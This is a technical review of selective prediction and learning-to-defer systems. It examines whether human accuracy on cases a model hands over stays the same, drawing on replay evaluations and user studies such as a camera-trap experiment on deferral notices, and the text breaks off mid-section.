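# How People Respond When AI Models Abstain: User Studies of Selective Prediction and Learning to Defer

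## How selective prediction and learning to defer hand cases to people

Selective prediction and learning to defer are two ways of dividing decisions between a machine-learning model and a person. In selective prediction, a model abstains, or withholds its answer, on cases where it is likely to be wrong. An abstention that passes the case to a person to decide is called a deferral. In learning to defer, the rule for passing cases on is trained with data on how well both the person and the model perform. The hope is that the model handles most cases and people spend their time on the ones they decide better than it does. The team's gain depends on what people actually do with the cases they receive, and researchers have mostly estimated it by calculation.

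A chest X-ray shows how the calculation goes. Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a severe lung condition that doctors often diagnose late or miss altogether, and one of its signs is opaque patches in both lungs. Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, compared nine physicians with a model on 414 X-rays from 115 patients at one health center. The model outputs a probability that the signs are present, and the researchers treated anything between 0.357 and 0.643 as unsure. That took in 20.8% of the scans. These were hard for everyone: the physicians got 69.8% of them right, against 80.8% over the whole set, and the model got 59.6%, against 84.7% over the whole set. So the better reader overall was the worse reader here. If the model decides whenever it is confident and a physician's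 reading counts otherwise, accuracy comes out at 86.9%, and about four scans in five need no physician at all. (The confidence intervals for 84.7% and 86.9% overlap a good deal, so the gain of 2.2 points is a soft number.)

The physicians had graded scans from the whole set, and the researchers later substituted a physician's grade wherever the model was unsure. No physician saw a deferral notice, which is a message saying that the software had declined to read the scan. The 86.9% figure depends on the assumption that such a notice would not have changed the physicians' grades.

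### Abstaining on confidence alone

The older name for selective prediction is the reject option, which *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces to papers that Chow and Hellman published in 1970. A model may need to abstain because a case is ambiguous, meaning that the measurements fit more than one answer. Two patients can have identical readings and different diseases, and more training data won't separate them. A model may also need to abstain because a case is novel, meaning that it is far from anything in the training data. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) mentions a medical system that withholds predictions for patients younger than any it had seen in training.

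A selective prediction system has a predictor and a selection function that returns 1 for "answer" and 0 for "abstain". The selection function usually compares a confidence score, such as the probability the model gives to its top answer, with a threshold. The model answers the cases that score above the threshold, and their share of all cases is the coverage. The rest go to people, and their share is the deferral rate. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is a good guide to correctness, raises accuracy on the cases the model still answers. A designer can fix the coverage and minimize errors on the answered cases, or fix a tolerable error rate and maximize coverage.

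Chow's version instead assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and $c$ to an abstention. Answering with confidence $p$ carries an average penalty of $1-p$, so the model should answer only when $1-p$ is at most $c$, that is, when $p$ is at least $1-c$. With $c = 0.1$, it answers when its confidence is at least 90%. The abstention penalty represents different things in different applications, and *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) gives the examples of additional medical tests and of a spoken-dialog system that routes a call to a customer representative. But the penalty is the same for every case, and the rule doesn't account for how good the representative is.

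### Adding the human's expected accuracy

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* to fill that gap. They imagine a model for detecting melanoma that is very inaccurate on tumors without pigment. A confidence rule would send all of those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should keep them. Where the doctor is very accurate, the model should hand over even cases it is only mildly unsure about.

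Write $y$ for the truth, $f(x)$ for the model's answer to case $x$, and $h$ for the human's answer. The deferral rule $r(x)$ is 1 when the case goes to the human and 0 when the model keeps it. The deferral loss, in a form that follows Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, is

$$L(f,r) = \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{I}[f(x)\neq y] \;+\; r(x)\,\big(\mathbb{I}[h\neq y] + c\big)\Big]$$

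where $\mathbb{I}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. On a kept case $r(x)=0$, so only the left-hand term survives, and the loss is 1 if the model is wrong. On a deferred case only the right-hand term survives. The loss is then 1 if the human is wrong, plus a deferral cost $c$ whether or not the human is wrong, because a person's time costs something even when the answer is correct. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over cases. With $c=0$ the whole expression is just the team's error rate, and one minus it is team accuracy: the share of all cases that end in a correct decision, whether the model or the person made it.

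*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) weights the human's error and also includes a constant penalty for deferring, so a designer can count a human mistake more or less heavily than a model's. In *Who Should Predict?* (2023), Mozannar, Lang and colleagues mostly set this penalty to zero and cap the deferral rate to account for limited human time.

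The best rule follows from comparing the two halves of the loss for a single case. Keeping the case costs one minus the model's chance of being right, and deferring it costs one minus the human's chance, plus $c$. So the system should defer when

$$\mathbb{P}(h = y \mid x) - c \;\geq\; \max_k \mathbb{P}(y = k \mid x).$$

Mozannar and Sontag prove the version with $c=0$. The right-hand side is the model's confidence (for an ideal model), which is all that selective prediction uses. Learning to defer adds the left-hand side. If the model is 60% sure and the human is right half the time, selective prediction with a threshold of 70% passes the case on, and learning to defer keeps it. If the model is 85% sure and the human is right 95% of the time, selective prediction keeps the case, and learning to defer passes it on, provided that the penalty for deferring is less than a tenth of the penalty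 for an error. Madras and colleagues show that if the human's expected loss is the same on every case, the deferral loss reduces to Chow's fixed penalty, and the two methods coincide.

In practice a designer knows neither probability and has to estimate both. Mozannar and Sontag do this by giving an ordinary classifier one extra output, "defer", next to its outputs for the possible answers. For each training case their training loss is

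$$-\log s_y(x) \;-\; \mathbb{I}[h=y]\,\log s_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

where $s_y$ and $s_{\text{defer}}$ are the shares of probability that the network puts on the true answer and on deferring. The left-hand term is the usual one for training a classifier. The other term is present only for cases that the human got right, and there it pushes the network toward "defer". Everything the system learns about the person therefore comes from one column in the training data, the person's answer to each case.

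Filling that column is expensive. Mozannar and colleagues point out that each training case needs both a true label and a separate human answer. In their X-ray example, the true label might come from a consensus of three or more radiologists, and the human answer from a single radiologist outside that panel. Researchers often fill the column with recorded labels, which are human answers collected earlier without AI, or with answers from a synthetic expert, a computer-generated stand-in for a human decision maker.

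### Two workflows that studies often mix

The deferral loss describes a workflow in which the model decides some cases without human review and a person decides the cases it defers. Mozannar and Sontag give online content moderation as a current example, where an algorithm filters material that is easy to detect and human moderators screen the rest.

Many studies of people and AI instead use an advisory workflow, in which the person decides every case and sees the model's prediction on some of them. When the model abstains, the person decides without a prediction, but the model hasn't handed over the case because the person was always going to decide it. The survey *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes human oversight, where a person sees a prediction and accepts or overrides it, from learning to abstain, where either the model or the person decides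 each case, but not both.

In the split workflow, a model error on a kept case becomes the final answer, whereas in the advisory workflow the person may catch the error or copy it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when it is wrong. Mozannar and colleagues give this kind of over-reliance as a motive for deferral, because a person who never sees the model's answer cannot rely on it. Team accuracy in the advisory workflow is the person's accuracy over all cases, with and without a prediction on screen, while the deferral loss above has no term for human answers to cases the model keeps. A finding that people do well when an adviser withholds predictions on hard cases is therefore weak evidence about the overall accuracy of a split system, where people never see most cases.

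Some real arrangements divide cases between a model and people, but also give people the model's advice on the cases they handle. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes fraud detection for online merchants, where a model processes most purchases and analysts review a small fraction, perhaps 5%. The analysts also see the model's score for each purchase they review, which serves as advice. Leitão and colleagues see a conflict between this arrangement and the usual form of learning to defer. Training the classifier and the deferral rule together lets the classifier specialize in the cases it keeps and neglect the others, which makes its output useless as advice on the cases that people receive.

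People can also hand cases to the model. Farzaneh and colleagues calculated how accurate the ARDS diagnoses would be if the model's reading were used only when a physician was unsure. Accuracy was 82.4%, lower than the model's alone, in part because the physicians marked themselves as highly uncertain on only 5.6% of the scans, so the model's reading was rarely used.

### The invariance assumption

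The term $\mathbb{P}(h=y\mid x)$ in the deferral rule has only the case behind the bar. A person at work has more than the case in front of them. Let $n$ be the deferral notice, $o$ any model output on the screen, and $s$ the other cases the person has received. The invariance assumption is that none of this matters:

$$\mathbb{P}(h = y \mid x, n, o, s) \;=\; \mathbb{P}(h = y \mid x).$$

Researchers can use recorded labels to estimate how accurately people decide cases when they aren't told that a model has deferred, see no model output, and work through cases that no model has filtered. Applying that estimate to a deployed system requires assuming that people decide deferred cases as they would with no AI involved.

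Papers in the field usually assume that human performance does not depend on the deferral policy, and they build this into the setup without naming it. Madras and colleagues call the human decision maker "a fixed, unknown black-box". Mozannar and colleagues and *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* both define the human as a fixed predictor, a function from cases to answers. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists changes in expert behavior among the things that would need a model beyond its setting. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) explicitly describe the independence of human performance from the deferral policy as a common assumption and set out to challenge it.

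The assumption rules out only that the act of deferring changes the human's answer. The human can still be bad at the task. Madras and colleagues simulated decision makers who were biased or inconsistent, and the method is meant to work around such flaws. Deferred cases can also be harder than average, as the ARDS scans were, since difficulty belongs to $x$. Estimating team accuracy requires slightly less than the full equation, because gains on some deferred cases can cancel losses on others and leave the average unchanged. This cancellation does not help the rule for choosing which cases to defer, since that rule compares human and model one case at a time.

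The equation can fail because telling people that the model abstained may change how they judge the case. A radiologist who sees "The model could not decide this one" learns that the case is probably ambiguous or strange. She might slow down and look again, but she might also lose confidence in a correct first impression or start looking for something exotic. Reasoning alone can't settle whether the notice helps or hurts, but user studies now test this, and the other ways the equation can fail, with live participants.

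Showing the model's tentative answer with a deferred case can also affect the person's decision, because automation bias can pull them toward an unreliable answer. On the ARDS scans that the model was unsure about, its best guess was right 59.6% of the time, ten percentage points less often than unaided physicians. Physicians who gave that guess much weight could easily do worse than those who never saw it, though physicians who could tell when it was sound might do better than either group.

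The remaining way a deferral system can affect a person's decision on a case is through the other cases they receive. The system changes how many cases a person sees, how hard they are and what mix of answers is correct. Pesenti and colleagues give the example of an airport screener whose system passes on mostly false alarms (false positives), which are bags containing pointed but harmless objects. The screener learns to let pointed objects through, and then misses a dangerous one in a similar bag (a false negative). The screener might have examined the same scan properly if it had come in a more even mix of bags.

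Workload and fatigue also belong partly under this heading. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) replaces $\mathbb{P}(h=y\mid x)$ with $\mathbb{P}_t(h_t=y\mid x)$, where $t$ is the position of a case in the sequence the person works through. This relaxes the assumption for $s$ but not for $n$ or $o$. To justify the change, the paper cites a mammography exercise with 197 radiologists, in which specificity, the share of disease-free cases that readers correctly clear, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. This is evidence that accuracy can change substantially for reasons outside the image. It is weaker evidence about deferral, which might increase fatigue by sending people only hard cases or reduce it by sending them far fewer cases.

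### What a failure costs

In a hypothetical example, a model faces 1,000 cases and defers 200 of them. It gets 95% of the 800 kept cases right, which is 760. It would have gotten 70% of the other 200 right, so alone it would score 760 + 140 = 900, or 90.0%. Recorded human accuracy on those 200 cases is 80%, so the team makes 760 + 160 = 920 correct decisions, for an accuracy of 92.0%.

Now suppose that people who receive the 200 cases from the system get 72% right. The total is then 760 + 144 = 904 correct, or 90.4%. A drop of one-tenth from the recorded human accuracy has removed four-fifths of the gain.

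| Human accuracy on the 200 deferred cases | Deferred cases correct | Team accuracy | Difference from the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (recorded) | 160 | 92.0% | +2.0 points |
| 72% (live) | 144 | 90.4% | +0.4 points |
| 70% | 140 | 90.0% | 0 |
| 65% | 130 | 89.0% | −1.0 point |

This is because the model answers the kept cases either way, so they cancel out of the comparison. The gain from deferring equals the deferral rate times the human's margin over the model on the deferred cases: 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.70) on the recorded figures and 0.2 × (0.72 − 0.70) on the live ones. A modest drop in human accuracy, from 80% to 72%, therefore cuts the gain by four-fifths. At 80%, 200 human decisions produce 20 extra correct answers, so deferral is worthwhile as long as avoiding one error is worth more than the effort of ten decisions. At 72%, they produce only four, so avoiding one error must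 be worth more than the effort of fifty.

The routing would also be wrong. On one of the 200 cases, the model may have a 75% chance of being right and the human an 80% chance, according to the recorded labels. With no penalty for deferring, the rule passes the case to the human. If the human's chance of being right is only 72% in live use, the model should have kept the case, but a system trained on recorded labels cannot detect this error.

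The ARDS figures follow much the same pattern as the invented ones. Deferring 20.8% of scans with a margin of 10.2 points gives a gain of about 2.1 points, close to the 2.2 that Farzaneh and colleagues report. The gain would fall to about half a point if physicians were 8 points less accurate on the deferred scans, and rise to nearly 4 points if the warning made them read more carefully and they were 8 points more accurate.

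## Tests that replay recorded or simulated human decisions

Most learning-to-defer experiments calculate their team scores by replay, as the ARDS study did. The researchers take recorded or simulated human answers and count them as the answers people would give to deferred cases.

### From stored answers to a team score

Mozannar and colleagues ran a typical replay in 2023. Each case in their data had an input (such as a photo), a true label and one human answer. They randomly assigned 70% of the cases to training, 10% to validation and 20% to testing. They used the training cases to teach the system to classify inputs and to score how strongly each case calls for a human. Then they used the validation cases to find the score cutoff that gave the highest team accuracy. For each test case, they counted the model's answer if the score was below the cutoff and the stored human answer if it was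 above. The team score was the share of these answers that were correct.

| Photo | Model's answer | Stored human answer | Who decides | Team correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat | cat | model | yes |
| Dog | dog | cat | model | yes |
| Deer | horse | deer | human | yes |
| Truck | car | truck | human | yes |
| Frog | frog | bird | human | no |

In this invented example, the model and the human each get three of the five photos right alone, but the team gets four. It would have gotten all five without the unnecessary deferral of the frog photo. The team's 80% accuracy can be calculated without anyone looking at a photo.

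Looking up a stored answer takes no new human work, so researchers can also move the cutoff and rescore the team at any deferral rate. But the stored answer to the deer photo stays the same whether the system defers one photo in ten or nine in ten. A live annotator would see a small set of odd photos in the first case and nearly the whole collection in the second, and might answer differently. Mozannar and colleagues repeated each run five times on different random splits, but the resulting error bars reflect random variation in splitting and training, not how much people vary from one work situation to another.

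### Synthetic experts

Human answers are expensive to collect, so many replays simulate them. One way is to train a second model to act as the expert. Madras and colleagues did this with data on criminal reoffending and on health, and gave the expert model some extra features to imitate what a person on the spot might know. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) avoids such experts because two models that use the same algorithm and mostly the same features may agree with each other far more than a person and a model would. The simulated expert would then fail on the same cases as the model, which would make deferral look less useful than it is.

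Other tests define the expert's skill by a rule. Mozannar and Sontag used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, and invented an expert who is perfect on $K$ of the classes and guesses at random on the others. With $K=5$, this expert gets all of one half of the pictures right and a tenth of the other half, or 55% overall. No real annotator is perfect on some of these classes and reduced to guessing on the rest. The expert's skill also depends only on the picture's class, so a deferral method only has to find the boundary between the two groups of classes.

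FiFAR is an attempt at something more lifelike. It is a public dataset built on a million artificial applications for bank accounts, some of them fraudulent, with decisions by 50 synthetic fraud analysts. The program starts from the correct answer and flips it with a probability that depends on the application. If 1 means "reject as fraud" and 0 means "accept", an analyst's two error rates are

$$\mathbb{P}(h=1\mid y=0,x)=\sigma\big(\beta_0-\alpha z(x)\big),\qquad \mathbb{P}(h=0\mid y=1,x)=\sigma\big(\beta_1+\alpha z(x)\big),$$

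$$z(x)=\frac{w\cdot x+w_M M(x)}{\sqrt{w\cdot w+w_M^2}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The parameters $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ set the base rates of false positives and false negatives. The weights $w$ determine which features of the application matter, and $\alpha$ controls how much the error rate varies between applications. With $\beta_0=-3$, an honest application with $\alpha z(x)=0$ has about a 5% chance of rejection, and one with $\alpha z(x)=-1$ has about a 12% chance.

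$M(x)$ is a fraud model's score, rescaled to be zero at the alert threshold, and $w_M$ is the analyst's dependence on it. If $w_M$ is negative, a high score makes the analyst more likely to reject a case, whether or not it is fraudulent. FiFAR is therefore unusual in building the AI's influence into its simulated analysts' decisions. Alves and colleagues created a standard group of analysts, a group that the score influences heavily, a group that is more likely to wrongly reject older applicants, and a group that uses few features. They also capped how many cases each analyst can take per batch.

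However, the designers chose $w_M$ rather than measuring it. The dataset limits workloads, but workload isn't in the formula, so an analyst at the limit is as accurate as an idle one. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) report in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that their assignment method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average with teams of nine synthetic analysts. That result applies to analysts who follow a formula of this kind.

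### Reused human labels

Tests that replay real human answers use a small set of datasets. CIFAR-10H adds human labels to 10,000 of the CIFAR-10 pictures. ImageNet-16H has 1,200 pictures at four levels of added visual noise. Other datasets contain crowd workers' labels of about 25,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neither, Galaxy Zoo volunteers' descriptions of galaxies, people's guesses about whether 1,000 criminal defendants would reoffend, and radiologists' readings of about 4,400 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health.

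In these datasets, the decisions attributed to "the human" often come from many different people. For the tweets and the X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues pick one annotator at random for each case, so the system can learn what annotators in general find hard, but not that a particular radiologist is good at spotting collapsed lungs. Alves and colleagues knew of only two public real-world datasets suited to research on deferring to individual team members: the X-rays, with 22 readers, and a set of 1,471 tweets labeled by 170 crowd workers, each labeling about 87.

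Scoring can also be biased when the true label is a consensus of annotators, because an annotator who contributed to the consensus is scored partly against their own answer. Farzaneh and colleagues avoided this in the ARDS study by recomputing the reference diagnosis for each physician from the other physicians' grades.

### Two method papers and their scores

By their own account, Mozannar and colleagues' 2023 comparison of deferral methods was the broadest up to then. It is history now, but its numbers show how much depends on where the human answers come from. The paper's new training loss, in the notation used earlier for the network's probability shares, is

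$$-2\log\Big(s_y(x)+\mathbb{I}[h=y]\,s_{\text{defer}}(x)\Big).$$

Mozannar and Sontag's older loss penalizes the network for giving the true answer a low probability, even on cases it defers. The new loss adds the probabilities of the true answer and of deferring before taking the logarithm, so when the human is right, the network can either answer correctly or defer. If the human is right and the network puts 10% on the true answer and 80% on deferring, the old loss is $-\log 0.1-\log 0.8$, or about 2.5, while the new one is $-2\log 0.9$, or about 0.2. The classifier can therefore be less accurate on cases that the human handles well. For the real datasets, the researchers mixed in some ordinary classifier training, which partly restores the penalty for low probability on the true answer.

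The table compares the team accuracy of this method with that of plain selective prediction.

| Task | Source of human answers | New method | Selective prediction | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, perfect split possible | synthetic | 97.9% | 88.2% | +9.7 |
| Artificial data, no perfect split | synthetic | 87.9% | 79.7% | +8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, expert perfect on 5 classes | synthetic | 79.5% | 74.7% | +4.8 |
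| Reoffending | people | 67.0% | 67.8% | −0.8 |
| CIFAR-10H | people | 96.9% | 96.6% | +0.3 |
| Hate speech | people | 92.4% | 92.6% | −0.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | people | 91.2% | 91.0% | +0.2 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95 | people | 86.5% | 87.5% | −1.0 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 110 | people | 80.2% | 80.9% | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | people | 75.5% | 75.6% | −0.1 |
| X-ray, collapsed lung | people | 97.6% | 97.2% | +0.4 |
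| X-ray, airspace opacity | people | 91.3% | 89.9% | +1.4 |

Learning about the human raises accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points when the experts are synthetic, but makes almost no difference with real human answers, where selective prediction does better on five of the nine tasks. Most of these gaps are too small to mean much, since a fifth of ImageNet-16H is only 240 pictures and one point is two or three of them. The most likely explanation is that the synthetic experts have sharply bounded skills, which learning to defer is good at finding, while real annotators mostly struggle with the same blurry pictures as the model. Mozannar and colleagues nonetheless conclude that their method achieves complementary team performance "in practice", meaning that team accuracy often exceeds both the human's and the classifier's, but no person in the experiment received a deferred case.

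*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) uses the same kind of test for systems with many experts. One experiment needs no live participants because its experts are synthetic, and they are largely redundant. As their number grows from 8 to 32, team accuracy under a multi-expert version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss falls from 81.5% to 71.2%, although a classifier with no experts gets about 91%. The paper's own method stays at about 92%. The drop comes from the training method. The older loss adds a reward for every expert who is right, so redundant experts distort the training.

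The paper also reports a replay on CIFAR-10H in which the team reaches 96.2% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The "experts" are 5, 10 or 20 of the human answers stored for each picture, and "expert 3" may be a different person on each picture. Team accuracy is the same with 5 experts as with 20. The 7-point gain therefore comes from having typical human answers for the hard pictures, and it depends on the invariance assumption.

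### Clinical replays of hidden predictions

Farzaneh and colleagues used their stored grades to compare several ways of combining a physician and a model on the same scans. Averaging the two ratings with weights was 87.1% accurate but required a physician to read every scan. Sending every disagreement to a second physician was also 87.1% accurate but required about 123 readings per 100 scans. Deferral was 86.9% accurate and needed only about 21 readings per 100 scans. It was more accurate than the physician alone for eight of the nine physicians, though the difference was statistically significant for only three. Physicians and model were both unsure on just 1.7% of the scans, which is good evidence that their weaknesses differ. Farzaneh and colleagues call the exercise retrospective and hypothetical, and add that physicians might have rated their own certainty differently if they had known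 they could pass an uncertain scan to the model.

Similar designs exist for other organs. CoDoC, a deferral system for medical diagnosis, uses a model's confidence scores to combine the strengths of the model and the radiologist. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies the idea to staging liver scarring and reports that its system reduced the need for radiologist assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%.

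The replays above concern the split workflow. In the advisory workflow, where a clinician decides every case, the corresponding approach is to hide the predictions most likely to mislead. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, using both live data and replay. Forty clinicians read 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI diagnosis and once without, two weeks apart and in random order. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. But in 132 of the 8,000 assisted readings, a clinician who was right without the AI accepted its wrong diagnosis. These readings made up 45.5% of the remaining errors. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

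That part of the study had live participants, but the test of hiding predictions was a simulation. Wang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to find the range of AI outputs that were more likely to mislead a clinician than to correct one. They then simulated a third round, using each clinician's unassisted answer inside that range and the assisted answer outside it. Automation bias fell by an estimated 41.7%, or about 55 of the 132 readings. That would improve accuracy over all 8,000 readings by at most 0.7 percentage points, before subtracting any helpful corrections lost by hiding the predictions. The estimate is probably too high, because they chose the range and evaluated it on the same readings.

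More importantly, a missing prediction carried no information in the unassisted round, since all 200 were missing. When a system hides only doubtful predictions, a clinician might take a missing one as a warning, and might also come to trust the displayed predictions more.

*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) took real triage and discharge decisions from emergency department records at two US hospitals and simulated the clinicians' reactions to the AI with two rules. Simulated clinicians change their minds only if the AI predicts a worse outcome than they did. They always accept such a warning for patients who are elderly, take many medications, have five or more chronic conditions or arrive with a severe complaint, and accept it 20% of the time for everyone else. A second model, the auditor, hides predictions that look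 unreliable. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk.

| Task and hospital | AI alone | Clinicians alone | All predictions shown | Best of three hiding strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Beth Israel Deaconess | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
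| Discharge, Beth Israel Deaconess | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Hiding predictions helps when clinicians are better than the AI and hurts when they are worse. This is plausible, but the discharge results are less impressive than they look. Showing every prediction lowers the Vanderbilt clinicians' score from 0.905 to 0.814 because the rules force them to accept every warning about, for instance, an elderly patient, so hiding predictions reverses a loss that the rules caused. At Beth Israel Deaconess, even the best hiding strategy is worse than leaving the clinicians alone. Brown and colleagues varied the 20% acceptance rate and found similar results, but they did not test removing either rule. They say they did not consider how users interpret a missing alert, and they present simulation as a way to screen ideas before a trial.

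### Estimating the effect of deferral

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat deferral like a medical treatment. Each case has two potential outcomes: whether the human would decide it correctly, and whether the model would. The effect of deferring the case is the first minus the second. If the model's answers to deferred cases were recorded, both outcomes are known for those cases, and the average effect is human accuracy minus model accuracy on them. This same difference determined the team's gain in the ARDS example.

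Sometimes the model's answers to deferred cases are not available, perhaps because a company won't give them to an auditor. Palomba and colleagues then use regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below the deferral cutoff. These cases have nearly the same score, but humans decided those on one side and the model decided those on the other, so a jump in accuracy at the cutoff is the effect of who decided. The method assumes that human and model accuracy would otherwise change smoothly at the cutoff, and it estimates the effect only for cases near it.

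The study applied both methods to stored labels. With 10% of cases deferred, human answers were more accurate than the model's by 26.5 percentage points on the deferred CIFAR-10H pictures and 29.5 points on the deferred tweets. On Galaxy Zoo, the effect was negative at most deferral rates, and the 9.6-point gain at 10% was not significant after correction for the number of tests. For X-rays, the gain reached 26.2 points for male patients with 20% of scans deferred, but was smaller for female patients and not significant at any rate, a difference that an overall team score would have hidden. Most comparisons at the cutoff were not significant, probably in part because the test sets were small.

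"Causal" here refers to the change of decision maker. Palomba and colleagues assume that the outcome of one case doesn't depend on which other cases the system defers, and they leave deferral's influence on human behavior to future work. Their formulas would also work on logs from a system in use, where people answered after a real deferral. The human accuracy would then include any reaction to the deferral notice, but researchers could not separate that reaction from ordinary skill without a comparison group that got the same cases and no notice.

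### What more stored answers cannot reveal

A replay can show that two parties fail on different cases, and it can expose a bad system with little effort. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lopez, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) found that models tested on intensive-care data were often unsure of their correct predictions and confident in their wrong ones, particularly for rarer conditions, so selective prediction could make performance substantially worse.

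Replays can also rank deferral rules for people whose behavior stays the same, and some rankings would hold even if behavior changed. If a deferral notice lowers people's accuracy by 8 points on every case they receive, two rules that each defer 20% of cases both lose 1.6 points of team accuracy, so their ranking stays the same. A rule that defers 40% loses 3.2 points, so a replay could easily give the wrong ranking for rules with different deferral rates.

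Recorded labels can't be used to measure how much deferral changes people's accuracy. Radiologists at two hospitals could read equally well without AI but respond differently to a deferral notice, which might raise accuracy on the deferred scans by 8 points at one hospital and lower it by 8 points at the other. The recorded labels from both hospitals would look the same, however many were collected, so a replay would give both the same team score. The only way to tell the hospitals apart is to defer cases to the radiologists and measure how accurately they read them.

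## An experiment on what people are told when a model defers

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, showed 198 people photographs that a model had deferred and varied the message with each one. People did better when the message mentioned the deferral and worse when it included the model's tentative answer. Under the invariance assumption, neither should have affected their performance.

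### The photographs and the deferral rule

The photographs come from Snapshot Serengeti, a project in which volunteers label pictures from motion-triggered cameras on the African savanna. About seven in ten pictures are blank, meaning they show no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. The blanks can be hard to pick out, since an animal may be camouflaged, far away or half out of the frame. Bondi and colleagues designed their system to remove the blanks before anyone identifies species.

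A group of models gives each picture $x$ a score $m(x)$ between 0 (blank) and 1 (animal). The system defers the picture if the score falls between two thresholds,

$$\theta_1 \le m(x) \le \theta_2,$$

and otherwise uses the models' answer. To set the thresholds, the researchers tried pairs of values on a grid and replayed volunteers' recorded labels for the pictures that each pair would defer. They kept the pair with the highest team accuracy at an acceptable deferral rate. In this replay a single volunteer was right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. Always picking whichever of the two was right would give 99.4%, so there was something to gain from combining them.

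They chose to defer about 1% of pictures. With some 109,000 pictures a month, that leaves people about 1,000 to check, which takes at most three hours. The paper compares this with 302 hours for checking everything, or ten seconds per picture. At its own estimate of one second for an easy picture, checking everything would take about 33 hours. On a test set of about 150,000 pictures, the system deferred 1,297. The model was right on 97.8% of the pictures it kept and would have been right on 57.7% of those it deferred.

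### Four messages

The participants came from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and received a flat £7 for 20 to 30 minutes of work. They learned what camera-trap pictures look like and how the AI would help, then practiced on ten pictures with its predictions, nine of which were correct. After that, each participant rated 80 new pictures on a scale from "definitely no animal present" to "definitely animal present". The model had deferred all 80, but nobody told the participants this. Each picture came with one of four messages:

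| Message | Wording (after the picture's number) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | (nothing) | 58.4% |
| Deferral notice only | "AI model deferred." | 61.9% |
| Prediction only | "AI model predicts no animal present." | about 56.5% |
| Both | "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present." | about 59% |

The two approximate figures follow from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report. Across pictures with and without a prediction, accuracy was 60.4% with the notice and 57.4% without it. It was 57.8% with the prediction and 60.2% without it. Both differences are statistically significant. The notice did not clearly help more when the prediction was absent (p = 0.38 for the interaction), so the safest reading is that the notice raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points and the prediction lowered it by about 2.4. For a single participant, the 3.5-point gap between the notice alone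 and no message amounts to 0.7 of a picture out of 20.

The study used a within-subject design, in which every participant saw 20 pictures with each of the four messages and never saw the same picture twice. A participant with sharp eyes or a good monitor therefore raises the scores for all four messages alike, which makes small differences between messages easier to detect.

The researchers chose the 80 pictures so that the model's accuracy would be exactly 50%. The set had 20 animals that the model found, 20 blanks that it recognized, 20 false positives and 20 false negatives, according to *Human-AI Collaboration for Conservation*, a set of slides by Bondi-Kelly, the paper's first author. An even split is useful for comparing how people react to right and wrong predictions, but it makes the paper's comparison between people given the notice (61.9%) and the model alone (50%) nearly meaningless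 as a measure of what deferral gains. The model would have been right on 57.7% of the deferred pictures in their natural mix.

The measured effect of the notice may partly reflect which pictures were paired with which messages. The researchers drew four random allocations of pictures to messages and gave each to about 50 participants. If the four were drawn independently, some messages got easier pictures by chance. If people's accuracy on individual pictures varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, for example, chance alone would typically separate two messages by about 3 points, nearly as much as the effect of the notice. The reported p-value (below 0.001) would not account for this, because it reflects variation among participants and treats the pictures as fixed. However, according to the paper, each picture appeared both with no message and with the prediction alone. That sounds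 more like a planned rotation, which would remove the problem.

### Why showing the prediction hurts

People plainly used the predictions. When Bondi and colleagues compared answers to the same picture with the prediction alone and with no message, agreement with the model rose by 8 percentage points on average. It rose by 11.6 points where people were unsure of their answers and by 4.5 points where they were confident. (This comparison is within pictures, so lucky allocations can't explain it.)

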